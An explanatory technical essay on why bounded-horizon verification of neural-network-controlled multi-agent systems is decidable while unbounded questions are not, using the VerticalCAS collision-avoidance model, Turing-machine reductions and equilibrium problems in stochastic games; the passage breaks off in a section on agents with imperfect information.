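# Why finite-horizon decidability matters for verifying multi-agent systems with learned components

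## What is being verified, and what a horizon is

A multi-agent system is a set of agents acting on a shared environment, such as aircraft in one airspace or cars at a junction. It has learned components if the agents rely on neural networks, trained on data rather than programmed by hand, for some of their perception or decisions. Verifying such a system means proving that a stated property holds in every situation the system could get into, whereas testing covers only the situations somebody tried. Whether an algorithm can produce the proof depends heavily on how many time steps the property covers, and above all on whether that number has a limit.

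Suppose two aircraft each have a collision-avoidance system built from neural networks. We might ask whether they will stay apart for the next 10 seconds, or whether they will always stay apart. For a broad class of systems, an algorithm can answer the first question, but no algorithm can answer the second correctly in every case.

### The example: VerticalCAS

Much of the research on this subject uses the same test system, VerticalCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, based it loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X, the family of systems that is to succeed the collision-avoidance equipment now on airliners. ACAS X takes its advice from a table that scores each action in each situation. The raw table needs hundreds of gigabytes, according to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the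 Applicability of Safety Nets*, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of working memory. Researchers use neural networks because they can approximate the table in far less memory. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) used them to shrink the VerticalCAS table from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes, and the networks still picked the table's advisory 94.9% of the time. The disagreements in the other 5.1% of cases may or may not be harmless, which is why people want a proof. VerticalCAS is still a proof of concept, so a theorem about it does not cover any equipment in service.

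In the original version one aircraft, the ownship, carries the system, and the other, the intruder, flies level. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, gave the intruder its own copy, so that both can climb and descend. Six quantities make up the state of this two-aircraft version, that is, everything the model records about a given moment:

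- the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, *h*, between −3,000 and 3,000 feet;
- the climb rate of each aircraft, up to 2,500 feet per minute in either direction;
- the number of seconds τ, at most 40, until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation;
- the last advisory that each pilot received.

The horizontal geometry enters only through the countdown τ. When it reaches zero the aircraft had better be at different altitudes.

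There are nine possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" leaves the pilot free, and two others are "do not climb" and "do not descend". Two more order a descent or a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, and the last four tell the pilot to strengthen a descent or climb to at least 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. The previous advisory is part of the state because it restricts the next one. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) explains that a strong order to climb immediately after "clear of conflict" could confuse a pilot.

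Each aircraft carries nine networks, one for each previous advisory, because nine small networks run faster than one large one. In the two-aircraft version, each network takes four inputs (*h*, the two climb rates and τ), passes them through seven hidden layers of 45 units, and outputs a score for each of the nine advisories. The pilot receives the advisory with the highest score. The intruder's networks receive the same inputs as the ownship's, but with the sign of *h* reversed and the climb rates swapped.

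These are ReLU networks. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get *z*, and outputs max(0, *z*). A unit is therefore either off, with output zero, or on, with output *z*. For any fixed choice of which of the 315 hidden units are on, the network computes a single linear formula plus a constant. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into finitely many regions with one such formula on each. Because the number of regions is finite, an algorithm could in principle visit them one by one, but there may be far too many for this to be practical. With four inputs, the 45 units of one layer can cut a region into at most 164,221 pieces, so seven layers allow up to about 3 × 10³⁶ regions.

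Time moves in steps of one second, the rate at which ACAS X updates its advice, according to *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021). In each step the networks output an advisory for each aircraft, each pilot picks an acceleration that the advisory permits, and the aircraft move. With climb rates *v* in feet per second and accelerations *a* in feet per second squared, the new state is

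h′ = h − (v_own − v_int) − ½(a_own − a_int),  v′ = v + a,  τ′ = τ − 1.

Suppose the intruder is 200 feet above the ownship and descending at 10 feet per second, while the ownship climbs at the same rate. The ownship's pilot hears "do not climb", the intruder's pilot hears "do not descend", and both comply by accelerating at 8 feet per second squared, about a quarter of gravity. After one second the gap is 200 − 20 + 8 = 188 feet, and the aircraft are closing at only 4 feet per second. After two seconds the gap is 188 − 4 + 8 = 192 feet and growing.

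That calculation assumed the same advisories in both seconds, but they may change. After the first second, the inputs to the ownship's networks go from 200, 10 and −10 to 188, 2 and −2, and a different advisory may now have the highest score. In a closed loop like this one, a network's output changes the environment, and the changed environment becomes the network's next input. Such a loop is harder to reason about than a network on its own. Earlier work had proved facts about single outputs of related networks, for example that the advice is a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer regard these as sanity checks, since a network can pass all of them and still steer two aircraft toward each other over several steps.

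The modeller partly chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins. In the two-aircraft model of Akintunde and colleagues, the agent is the pilot, who perceives through the networks, and an action is an acceleration. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) returns to a single equipped aircraft, but there the agent is the set of networks and its action is the advisory. The pilot is part of the environment and responds in one of several ways that the agent does not control. The choice of boundary doesn't change how the aircraft fly, but it matters when asking what an agent can achieve, because only agents choose their actions.

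### Horizons, and three lengths of play

Because pilots can choose what to do, one starting state leads to many possible runs, which are sequences of states the system could pass through. The horizon, K, is the number of steps, fixed in advance, over which someone checks a system or plays a game. A bounded property, such as "no collision within 10 steps", concerns only the first K steps. An unbounded property, such as "never a collision" or "the aircraft eventually level off", concerns all future steps.

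A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A reachability property concerns whether the system can, or must, reach a certain kind of state. Safety is often the negation of reachability, since "never a collision" means that no collision state is reachable. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A finite part of a run that ends in a collision refutes safety, but no finite part of a run refutes "the aircraft level off at some time", because they might do so in the next second. With a horizon, a finite part of a run can refute both kinds of property, since 10 steps in which the aircraft do not level off refute "the aircraft level off within 10 steps".

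The exact wording of a bounded property matters because "safe at step 10" is weaker than "safe at every step up to 10", and both forms appear in the literature. The definition of "safe" matters too. A near mid-air collision means less than 100 feet of vertical and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation, but Akintunde and colleagues call a state safe only if the vertical gap exceeds 100 feet, regardless of the time left before the aircraft would meet. Two aircraft at the same altitude 20 seconds before they would meet thus count as unsafe, although they could still recover. A check at whole seconds also misses what happens between them. In the worked example, the gap is smallest a quarter of a second after the first step, at 187.5 feet. The check misses this minimum by half a foot, which is negligible here, but faster aircraft or longer steps would increase the error.

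People often run together three different lengths of play.

In the first, play lasts at most K steps, and K is known beforehand. A VerticalCAS encounter has a natural limit like this because τ starts no higher than 40 and falls by one each second, so the aircraft lose horizontal separation within 40 steps. The limit covers only the period before that loss. In the later version of the model, τ stays at zero once it gets there and the run continues, so it still makes sense to ask about step 41 or step 4,000.

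Play can also be certain to stop with probability 1 without any fixed bound on its length. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, study users who send data packets over a shared channel. When two send at once, the packets may be lost, and each user waits a random time before trying again. If every attempt succeeds with at least some fixed positive probability, a packet gets through after finitely many attempts with probability 1, but for every K there is some chance that K attempts are too few. "The packet arrives" is therefore an unbounded property, even though the wait is almost surely finite. Adding a deadline, as in "the packet arrives within D time slots", makes it bounded.

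In endless play, properties and payoffs refer to an infinite run. For example, a property might require that the aircraft never collide, or a player might collect a reward at every stage. To keep the total reward finite, each stage's reward is usually multiplied by a discount factor (a number between 0 and 1) one more time than the previous stage's reward.

A "finite horizon" means that a bound K on the number of steps is given. A game that is certain to end eventually, but has no given K, does not have a finite horizon in this sense, so algorithms that rely on K do not apply to it directly.

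### What an algorithm can settle, and at what price

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly on every input in finite time. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm always confirms a yes but may run forever when the answer is no. For example, suppose an algorithm can decide, for any given K, whether these aircraft can collide within K steps. To find out whether they can ever collide, one can run it for K = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a collision is possible at step 700, the 700th check finds it. If no collision is ever possible, the checks go on forever, and no finite number of them proves that a collision is impossible.

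Undecidability rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every system in a class. It still allows a proof about one particular system, such as one that settles whether two given aircraft will stay apart for all time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) pursues guarantees of this kind, with no time limit, for vertical collision avoidance.

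A verifier, the program that does the checking, is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if it always reaches an answer and raises no false alarms. Simulation is neither sound nor complete, because it can find a collision but no number of uneventful simulated flights proves that there is none. The method of Julian and Kochenderfer is sound but incomplete. It divides the states into small cells and computes a set of cells that contains every state the system can reach, along with some it cannot. If that set contains no collision, the aircraft are safe. If it does, the collision may be real or may come from the extra states. Akintunde and colleagues translate the bounded question into exact constraints, aiming for both soundness and completeness.

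A decidable problem can still take a lot of computation to solve. If each of the two pilots can choose between two accelerations every second, there are four combinations per second, which gives about a million sequences over 10 seconds and about 10²⁴ over 40. Each sequence stands for infinitely many runs, because altitude and climb rate vary continuously. Computer scientists classify decidable problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. "Polynomial" below means growth no faster than some fixed power of that size.

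- **NP**: every yes has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there an input for which this network's top score is *climb*?" is an example.
- **coNP**: the same for every no. To refute "all runs are safe for K steps" it is enough to exhibit one bad run.
- **PSPACE**: a polynomial amount of memory suffices, however long the computation takes. Typical problems alternate between "some move" and "every reply" for many rounds.
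- **NEXPTIME**: like NP, except that the certificate and the time to check it may be exponentially large. Its mirror image, for no answers, is coNEXPTIME.

PSPACE contains NP and coNP, and is contained in NEXPTIME. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete for the class if it also belongs to it. The best known algorithms for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, but solvers are often much faster on the instances engineers encounter.

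### When the agents have aims of their own

So far we have treated the pilots' choices as a source of uncertainty. We can also treat them as decisions by agents with goals, and then we compute a set of strategies. A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, after each history, meaning everything that has happened up to that point.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example with three cars at an intersection. If the third car yields, the other two face the game below. The first number in each cell is car 1's payoff and the second is car 2's.

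| | Car 2 proceeds | Car 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 proceeds** | −1000, −100 | 5, −5 |
| **Car 1 yields** | −5, 5 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single agent gains by deviating alone. "Car 1 proceeds, car 2 yields" is an equilibrium because car 1 would drop from 5 to −10 by yielding, and car 2 from −5 to −100 by proceeding. The reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium. In a third, both cars randomise, with car 1 yielding with probability of about 0.86 and car 2 with probability of about 0.99. Their expected payoffs are then roughly −9.9 and −9.3, so both do worse than in either of the other two. An algorithm that is guaranteed only to find an equilibrium may therefore find one that is worse for every agent than the alternatives.

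Now suppose car 1 moves first, in full view of car 2, and car 2's strategy is to proceed no matter what. Car 1's best response is to yield, and if car 1 yields, car 2 can't do better than proceed. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it rests on a threat that car 2 would have no reason to carry out. If car 1 had already entered the intersection, car 2 would get −100 by proceeding and −5 by yielding. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because its strategies must form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches when everyone follows those strategies. In the only such equilibrium here, car 2 does the opposite of whatever car 1 did, so car 1 proceeds and receives a payoff of 5.

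Finding that equilibrium meant settling the last move first and then working back to the one before it. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) model the two aircraft as a game of this longer kind. Once a second, for K stages, both pilots choose accelerations at the same moment, and chance raises or lowers each pilot's trust in the advisories. A neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game is any game with simultaneous moves and chance in which agents perceive a continuous environment through neural networks and otherwise follow explicit rules. The agents' strategies have to cover every history before stage K and none after it, so there is always a last decision from which to work back.

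## Why no algorithm settles unbounded questions about a neural network in a loop

Without a bound K, there is no last decision to work back from, and verification also becomes harder. The simplest unbounded question is whether a loop, started from one known state, ever reaches a certain kind of state. No algorithm answers this correctly for every loop that contains a ReLU network, even with a single agent and no randomness. Akintunde and colleagues prove this in their 2021 paper on non-deterministic environments by constructing a loop that works as a computer.

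### A computer inside the loop

The computer is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program. It has a tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head that sits over one cell, and a finite list of internal states. Given the current state and the symbol under the head, a fixed table specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next state. The machine halts when it enters a designated accepting state. For any ordinary program, there is a Turing machine that computes the same thing.

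No algorithm can tell, for every machine and every input, whether the machine eventually halts. This result goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work. If such an algorithm existed, we could write a program that takes the text of any program, uses the algorithm to check whether that program halts when run on its own text, and then loops forever if the answer is yes or halts if the answer is no. When we run our program on its own text, the algorithm's answer is wrong either way.

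Akintunde and colleagues extend this impossibility to neural networks by a reduction. They give a mechanical procedure that converts any machine and input into a loop and a property, where the loop has the property exactly when the machine halts on that input. An algorithm that could decide whether any given loop has its property could therefore decide whether any given machine halts on its input.

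The tape symbols are 1, 2 and 0, where 0 stands for a blank cell. The state of the loop consists of four numbers: the machine's internal state, the tape to the left of the head, the symbol under the head, and the tape to the right. Each side of the tape is written as a decimal, with the cell next to the head as the first digit after the point, the cell after that as the second, and so on. An endless stretch of blanks is written as trailing zeros.

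Suppose the tape holds 1, 1, 2, 1 and the head is on the second cell. Then the left tape is 0.1, the head symbol is 1 and the right tape is 0.21. Now the table orders the machine to write 2 and move right. The new 2 becomes the nearest cell on the left, so we add it to the left number and divide by ten: (2 + 0.1)/10 = 0.21. The next head symbol is the first digit of the right tape. Ten times 0.21 is 2.1, so the symbol is 2, and the remaining 0.1 is the new right tape. The tape now holds 1, 2, 2, 1 with the head on the third cell. In general, if the machine writes *s* and moves right,

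left′ = (s + left)/10,  head′ = ⌊10 · right⌋,  right′ = 10 · right − ⌊10 · right⌋,

where ⌊x⌋ is the whole part of x. A move to the left swaps the roles of the two sides. If the table next orders a 1 and a move left, the three numbers become 0.1, 2 and 0.11.

So each step of the loop performs one step of the machine. If the accepting state has the highest number, |Q|, the machine halts if and only if the first of the four numbers eventually exceeds |Q| − 1. The condition to check at each step is a linear inequality on one component of the loop's state, no more complicated than "the vertical gap is under 100 feet".

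Nothing in this loop is random or unspecified, so it has only one run, and "some run reaches the target" means the same as "every run reaches the target". Both versions of unbounded reachability are therefore undecidable, and so is their negation, unbounded safety. Reachability is still semi-decidable, because we can run the loop and wait for it to reach the target, but safety is not even semi-decidable. If an algorithm could confirm safety whenever it held, we could run it alongside the simulation until one of them answered, and that would decide halting. Any sound method of proving safety for all time, including the search for invariants, must therefore fail on some safe systems.

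### How a continuous network reads a digit

Most of the update is addition and multiplication by constants, which a ReLU network does easily. But the update also takes the whole part of a number, which jumps at integers. For example, ⌊1.999⌋ is 1 and ⌊2⌋ is 2. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot reproduce these jumps. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) reject the 2021 construction for this reason in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*.

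One sentence in the proof relies on a network that computes the whole part of every number from 0 up to 3, and the objection that no such network exists is correct. But the proof doesn't need one, because it only takes the whole part of ten times a tape. The digits of a tape are 0, 1 or 2, so the largest possible tape is 0.222…, and ten times a tape always lies between 0 and 0.223, between 1 and 1.223, or between 2 and 2.223. The network only has to be right on these three intervals. In the gaps, its output can rise gradually from one value to the next.

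The network first computes y₁ = max(0, 3x − 4) and then z₁ = max(0, 1 − y₁). The value of z₁ is 1 until x reaches 4/3, falls steadily to 0 at 5/3, and stays there, so it changes only within a gap. The network also computes y₂ = max(0, 3x − 1) and z₂ = max(0, 1 − y₂), and z₂ falls from 1 to 0 between 1/3 and 2/3. The output is 2 − z₁ − z₂.

| x (ten times the tape) | z₁ | z₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
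| 0.21 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 (no tape gives this) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The last row shows the failure that Hosseini and colleagues had in mind. It would require the tape 0.15, but 5 is not a symbol. Writing and moving produce only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so a loop that starts on a proper tape stays on proper tapes. The theorem therefore still holds despite the objection, although the 2021 text should have restricted its claim to the encodings.

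The network also has to choose the update specified by the machine's table. The gaps help again because the internal state and the head symbol are whole numbers, so a network can turn each combination of them into a signal *c* that is 1 when the combination applies and 0 otherwise. For a value *v* between 0 and 1, the unit max(0, v + c − 1) outputs *v* if *c* is 1 and 0 if *c* is 0. Adding up one such term for every entry in the table gives the correct update.

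### What the proof needs

The numbers must be exact, because each cell of the simulated Turing machine's tape takes a digit and the tape may grow without limit. Rational numbers are enough, since only finitely many cells are in use at any moment. The loop must also contain a piecewise-linear component, and the number of steps must be unbounded, because the question is decidable when it covers at most K steps.

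The proof needs no chance, no second agent and no uncertainty about the starting state. Adding agents cannot make the general problem easier, because a system with several agents includes the case in which all but one of them do nothing. (Competition between players can cause undecidability of its own, without any networks.)

In the version above, the agent's network outputs the same constant whatever its input, and the environment performs the whole computation. To answer the objection that this is a theorem about complicated environments, Akintunde and colleagues reverse these roles. The network now computes the machine's next configuration and outputs it as its action, and the environment, which is now linear, takes that action as its next state. The construction needs nonlinearity in the network or the environment, but either will do. VerticalCAS is closer to the second version, since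 its equations of motion are linear once the accelerations are given.

The proof might require large networks, and its run starts from one exact point, whereas engineers usually ask about a whole box of starting states. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) address both limitations in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. For every Turing machine, they construct a ReLU network with only four units per layer that simulates the machine when each output is fed back as the next input. The number of layers grows with the size of the machine's table, but not with the length of the tape or the running time.

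The box is harder to handle because almost none of its points are proper tapes, and an improper one might enter the "halted" region by accident, which would make the loop's answer differ from the machine's. A network cannot repair such inputs beforehand. Proper tapes are separated by gaps, so a continuous function that turns every point of a box into a proper tape has to turn them all into the same one. Bournez and colleagues instead let the network detect bad inputs. They write tapes in base 4 with the digits 1 and 3, and use the fourth number as a flag. The flag starts at zero, rises as soon as the network reads a 0 or a 2, and never falls. The halted region includes only states in which the flag is still zero.

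This device allows the time limit to vary while everything else stays fixed. Deciding whether a four-unit-wide loop reaches a target region within K steps is NP-complete if the input gives K as K tally marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if it gives K in binary, where ten more digits make K about a thousand times as large. With no time limit, the problem is undecidable. Even estimating the lowest value the loop ever outputs, to within any margin smaller than 1/4, is undecidable.

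Replacing the ReLU units with smooth ones doesn't obviously avoid the problem either. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, considers networks that may also use the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. Deciding general logical statements about even a single pass through such networks is equivalent to a problem of Alfred Tarski's about arithmetic with the exponential function. That problem was still open when Bollig wrote.

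### Recurrent networks as computers

The idea of storing a tape in the digits of a number predates the 2021 theorem by about thirty years. A recurrent neural network processes a sequence step by step and feeds its internal values, called its hidden state, back in as part of its next input. A feedforward network in a loop with an environment can do the same, with the environment storing the values between steps. Akintunde and colleagues note this connection.

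*Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) showed that a recurrent network of fewer than 100,000 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine from a description of it. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) reduced the number of units to 1,058. There is therefore a single network with fixed weights whose eventual behaviour no algorithm can predict from every starting state.

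Their units clip a weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1. Two ReLU units can do the same, since the clipped value is max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1). They split the tape at the head into two stacks and write each in base 4, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. To read the top of a stack *q*, the network computes 4q − 2 and clips it. A stack with 1 on top and 0 below it is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16, which gives 1.25, clipped to 1. With the two symbols swapped, the stack is 7/16, which gives −0.25, clipped to 0. Only an empty stack has the value 0. As in the decimal version, this works because the encoding leaves gaps between possible stack values, which ordinary binary digits would not.

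The computer scientist Jordan Pollack had earlier built a universal network in which units could multiply each other's values, and had wrongly conjectured that the multiplication was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag also noted that a small change to the units can remove the undecidability. If every unit is a pure threshold that outputs only 0 or 1, the network has finitely many states, so the question whether a given unit ever takes the value 0 is decidable. They expected the question to be decidable for purely linear units too, but had no proof. Their clipped unit is in a sense a combination of the two, and with it the question is undecidable.

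Hosseini and colleagues use this work to prove the corresponding theorem for agents with memory. Their systems contain any number of agents, each of which may have a recurrent network and may see only part of the environment. The proof needs only one agent, which sees the whole environment and whose action becomes the environment's next state. A theorem about recurrent networks that Chen and colleagues published in 2018 then implies that it is undecidable whether the first component of the action ever exceeds a given constant between 0 and 1. The agents in the 2021 theorem had no memory of their own, so that theorem and the new one together show that it makes little difference to decidability whether the memory is in the agent or in its environment.

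Bollig reaches a similar conclusion without simulating a tape in the hidden state. A recurrent network reads a string of letters and outputs a score, and the question is whether any string scores at least 1/2. The letters come from outside the network, much as the pilots' choices do in VerticalCAS. The proof starts from a probabilistic automaton, which moves at random among finitely many states with probabilities that depend on the letter it reads. The network is deterministic. It keeps the automaton's current state probabilities in its hidden state and updates them exactly with each letter. In Bollig's two-state example, the letter α puts the automaton in the accepting state with probability 1/3, whatever its previous state, and the letter β swaps the two states. The string α therefore scores 1/3 and the string αβ scores 2/3. Here αβ reaches the threshold, but no algorithm can tell for every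 probabilistic automaton whether such a string exists.

### Real computers have finite memory

The main objection to this result is that no computer stores exact real numbers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that the Turing-completeness of recurrent networks depends on infinite precision and unlimited computation time. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) adds that networks in deep learning usually take one step per input, whereas the simulation may take any number. The point about time is fair for a network that reads a sentence and stops, but it applies less to a controller, which keeps taking steps for as long as the system runs.

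*Neural Computers* (2026) states that a particular recurrent network with finite precision has a fixed amount of memory and so cannot be Turing-complete. The same is true of a loop in which every variable has a fixed number of bits, and whether such a loop ever reaches a bad state is decidable in principle. The loop has finitely many states, so if it is deterministic, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. We can therefore run it until the first repetition and check whether it has reached a bad state. If the pilots have choices, we can explore the finite graph of states instead.

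Rounding also ruins the simulation quickly. A 32-bit number can hold only nine arbitrary decimal digits, so the machine would lose every cell beyond the ninth on either side. In the base-4 encoding of Bournez and colleagues, each shift of the tape also multiplies any error by 4, so an error in the sixteenth decimal place reaches the size of a whole digit after about 27 shifts. Wind disturbs a real aircraft by far more than such an error every second, so the aircraft will not carry out a long computation in the digits of its altitude.

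This suggests that loops that damp their errors might be easier to verify. Bournez and colleagues believe that a loop that never moves two states further apart avoids the worst complexity classes, but they leave this as an open problem. If they are right, it probably holds only for loops without outside input. Bollig's automata have a damping property, because applying the same table of probabilities to two distributions never increases the total difference between them, but the question about them is still undecidable.

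How useful it is to regain decidability depends on the number of states. The loop in the 2021 proof has four variables. At 32 bits each, they allow 2¹²⁸ states, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that visited a billion states per second would need about 10²² years to visit them all.

A cleverer algorithm can save memory, but it may not save time. The finite-precision loop is a huge graph with a short description, because a small program can compute the successor of any state. Deciding whether one state in such a graph is reachable from another takes only polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE if we count the bits of each variable as part of the input's size. It is also as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because the base-4 simulation runs exactly in binary arithmetic as long as the tape fits, and deciding whether a machine with a limited tape halts is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.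 Finite precision therefore makes the unbounded question decidable, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

Finite precision doesn't make verification easier even for a single pass through the network, without a loop. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) study the problem of deciding whether some permitted input leads to an output in a given region. This problem is NP-complete with exact fractions and linear constraints, and it remains NP-complete with rounded arithmetic. The hardness proof uses only the weights 0, 1/2 and 1 (some with a minus sign), which any reasonable number format represents exactly.

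The problem can become even harder when constraints may refer to individual bits and the input contains an exact network together with a number giving the bit-width to which the hardware will round it. It is then PSPACE-complete for fixed-point arithmetic. For general floating-point arithmetic, Alsmann and colleagues know only that it is PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME. They attribute the increase to the richer constraints and to the way the input states the bit-width. If the network is already rounded, the problem is NP-complete even with constraints on bits.

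Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, so insisting on finite precision also calls their guarantees into question. Alsmann and colleagues cite 2021 work by Jia and Rinard showing that the mismatch between exact and finite-precision arithmetic can invalidate a formal guarantee. For example, a proof that two aircraft with idealised networks never collide does not automatically cover the rounded networks that the real aircraft would run.

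Finally, the limit on memory disappears again if the network can store things elsewhere. *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* proves that a 54-unit network with fixed precision and a memory module that recruits new units whenever it needs more room can simulate a universal Turing machine, in time proportional to the machine's own. *Neural Computers* lists growing parameters and growing context (the text a model can look back on) as ways existing systems approach unlimited memory.

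A Turing machine is a finite controller with an unlimited tape. An agent whose network has 8-bit weights has the same design if it can write notes to a file and read them later. Real disks are finite, but listing all their possible contents is as impractical for verifying this agent as it is for checking whether a large ordinary program halts. Listing works when the state is small. For example, a controller with two 8-bit variables has 65,536 states, and a laptop can go through all of them in well under a second.

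## Why endless play can be undecidable even without neural networks

With several players, questions about endless play can be undecidable even if the game has finitely many states and no neural network. A strategy may depend on the whole history, which grows without limit, so strategies can add unlimited memory to a finite game.

### Asking for an equilibrium with given payoffs

*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) studies games in which players move a token around a finite graph. Each vertex belongs either to a player, who chooses where the token goes next, or to chance, which picks the next vertex with fixed probabilities. Players move one at a time and see everything that happens. Each player either wins or loses, and a player might win, for instance, if the token reaches certain final vertices.

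These games always have a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises and every strategy needs only finite memory. But an earlier algorithm can return an equilibrium in which every player loses with probability 1, even when the same game has another in which they all win. This motivates asking whether a game has an equilibrium in which each player's probability of winning lies within given limits. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that no algorithm can decide this, even for games with ten players where the only requirement is that player 0 wins with probability 1.

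The proof is another reduction from the halting problem, this time for two-counter machines. Each machine has a finite program and two counters that hold whole numbers. It can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether the counter is zero, which is enough to compute anything a Turing machine can. In the game, player 1 chooses the next instruction and player 0 maintains the counters. To represent the value *i*, player 0 sends the token round a loop *i* times. Each round has a 1/2 chance of throwing the token out, so it stays in for all *i* rounds with probability 1/2ⁱ.

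Eight more players check the arithmetic. Each counter has one pair of checkers for odd steps and one for even steps. Call the members of a pair A and B. At each step they check, A may leave the game and win with probability 1/3, or B may leave and win with probability 1/6. Player 0 loses if either leaves. If everyone stays, A's and B's chances of winning add up to 1/2. So A leaves if A's chance is below 1/3. If A's chance is above 1/3, B's is below 1/6, so B leaves. Player 0 can therefore win with probability 1 in an equilibrium only if A's chance is 1/3 at every step.

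Later steps contribute 1/12 of that 1/3, so A's chance of winning during the current step or the next one must be 1/4. Suppose the next instruction is to add one, and let *c* and *c′* be the probabilities that represent the counter before and after. A's chance over the two steps is then

1/4 − c/16 + c′/8,

which equals 1/4 only if c′ = c/2, and halving the probability is the same as adding one to the counter. If the counter stands at 1 and player 0 fails to add anything, *c* and *c′* are both 1/2 and A's chance is 9/32 instead of 8/32. B's chance falls by the same amount, so B leaves.

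Therefore, an equilibrium in which player 0 wins with probability 1 exists if and only if the machine runs forever. Like unbounded safety, this problem is not even semi-decidable.

After each simulated step, the game continues with probability 1/2, so it lasts two steps on average. But player 0's strategy must also cover step 1,000, which play reaches with probability 1/2⁹⁹⁹, and a mistake there would give one of the checkers a tiny incentive to leave. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) notes that the theorem holds even for games that end with probability 1 whatever the players do. It also proves that an approximate version of the question is decidable for these games. This fits the construction, since nothing after about 20 steps matters if gains smaller than one in a million are ignored.

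### Finding an equilibrium and checking one

In *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) ask whether a formula such as "never a collision" holds with probability 1 in some Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. This question is closer to ordinary verification. The formula is written in linear temporal logic, which describes a run with operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". Each player's goal is also a formula in this logic, and each player maximises the probability that its own goal comes true.

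This problem is undecidable with three players who take turns. Ummels and Wojtczak's earlier proof for strategies without randomisation needed nine players. The three-player proof again simulates a two-counter machine, and the further formula requires that the machine never halts. Two checkers are enough because a temporal formula can combine several checks, such as those on the odd and even steps. One counter uses powers of 1/2 and the other powers of 1/3, presumably so that an error in one cannot cancel an error in the other.

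Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier. The proposal gives each player a strategy, written as a finite automaton. We fix every strategy except one, which leaves a single player facing chance, and use known algorithms to compute that player's highest probability of reaching its goal. If this probability is higher than the one the proposed strategy achieves, the player gains by deviating and the proposal is not an equilibrium. Otherwise we move on to the next player. Hyland and colleagues show that this check is PSPACE-complete if players deviate only to strategies with little memory. For finite-memory strategies in general, it is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. So if we already have the agents' strategies in this form, we can in principle check whether they form an equilibrium in endless play.

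We cannot do the check by searching through candidate strategies, because there are infinitely many and the right one may not be a finite automaton. Ummels and Wojtczak show this with a machine whose only operation is adding one to a counter. In the corresponding game, player 0 has to produce the probability 1/2ⁿ at step *n* for every *n*, which no strategy with finite memory can do.

### Partners who see different things

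Verification can also be undecidable when agents share a goal, even without chance. In *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, Dima and Ţiplea (2011) show that it is undecidable whether two agents can keep a system out of an error state forever, whatever a third agent does. ATL (alternating-time temporal logic) is a language for such statements about what a coalition can force. The agents have imperfect information, so each sees only part of the state, and perfect recall, so each remembers everything it has seen. Mihalis Yannakakis had announced the undecidability in a personal communication in 1997, and other authors cited it for years before a formal proof appeared.

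The proof relies on the rule that an agent must act the same way after histories it can't tell apart. Agent 3's choices split play into many possible runs. One run stands for the first cell of a Turing machine's tape, another for the gap to its right, another for the second cell, and so on. All the runs of a given length together represent the whole tape, and no single run contains the computation.

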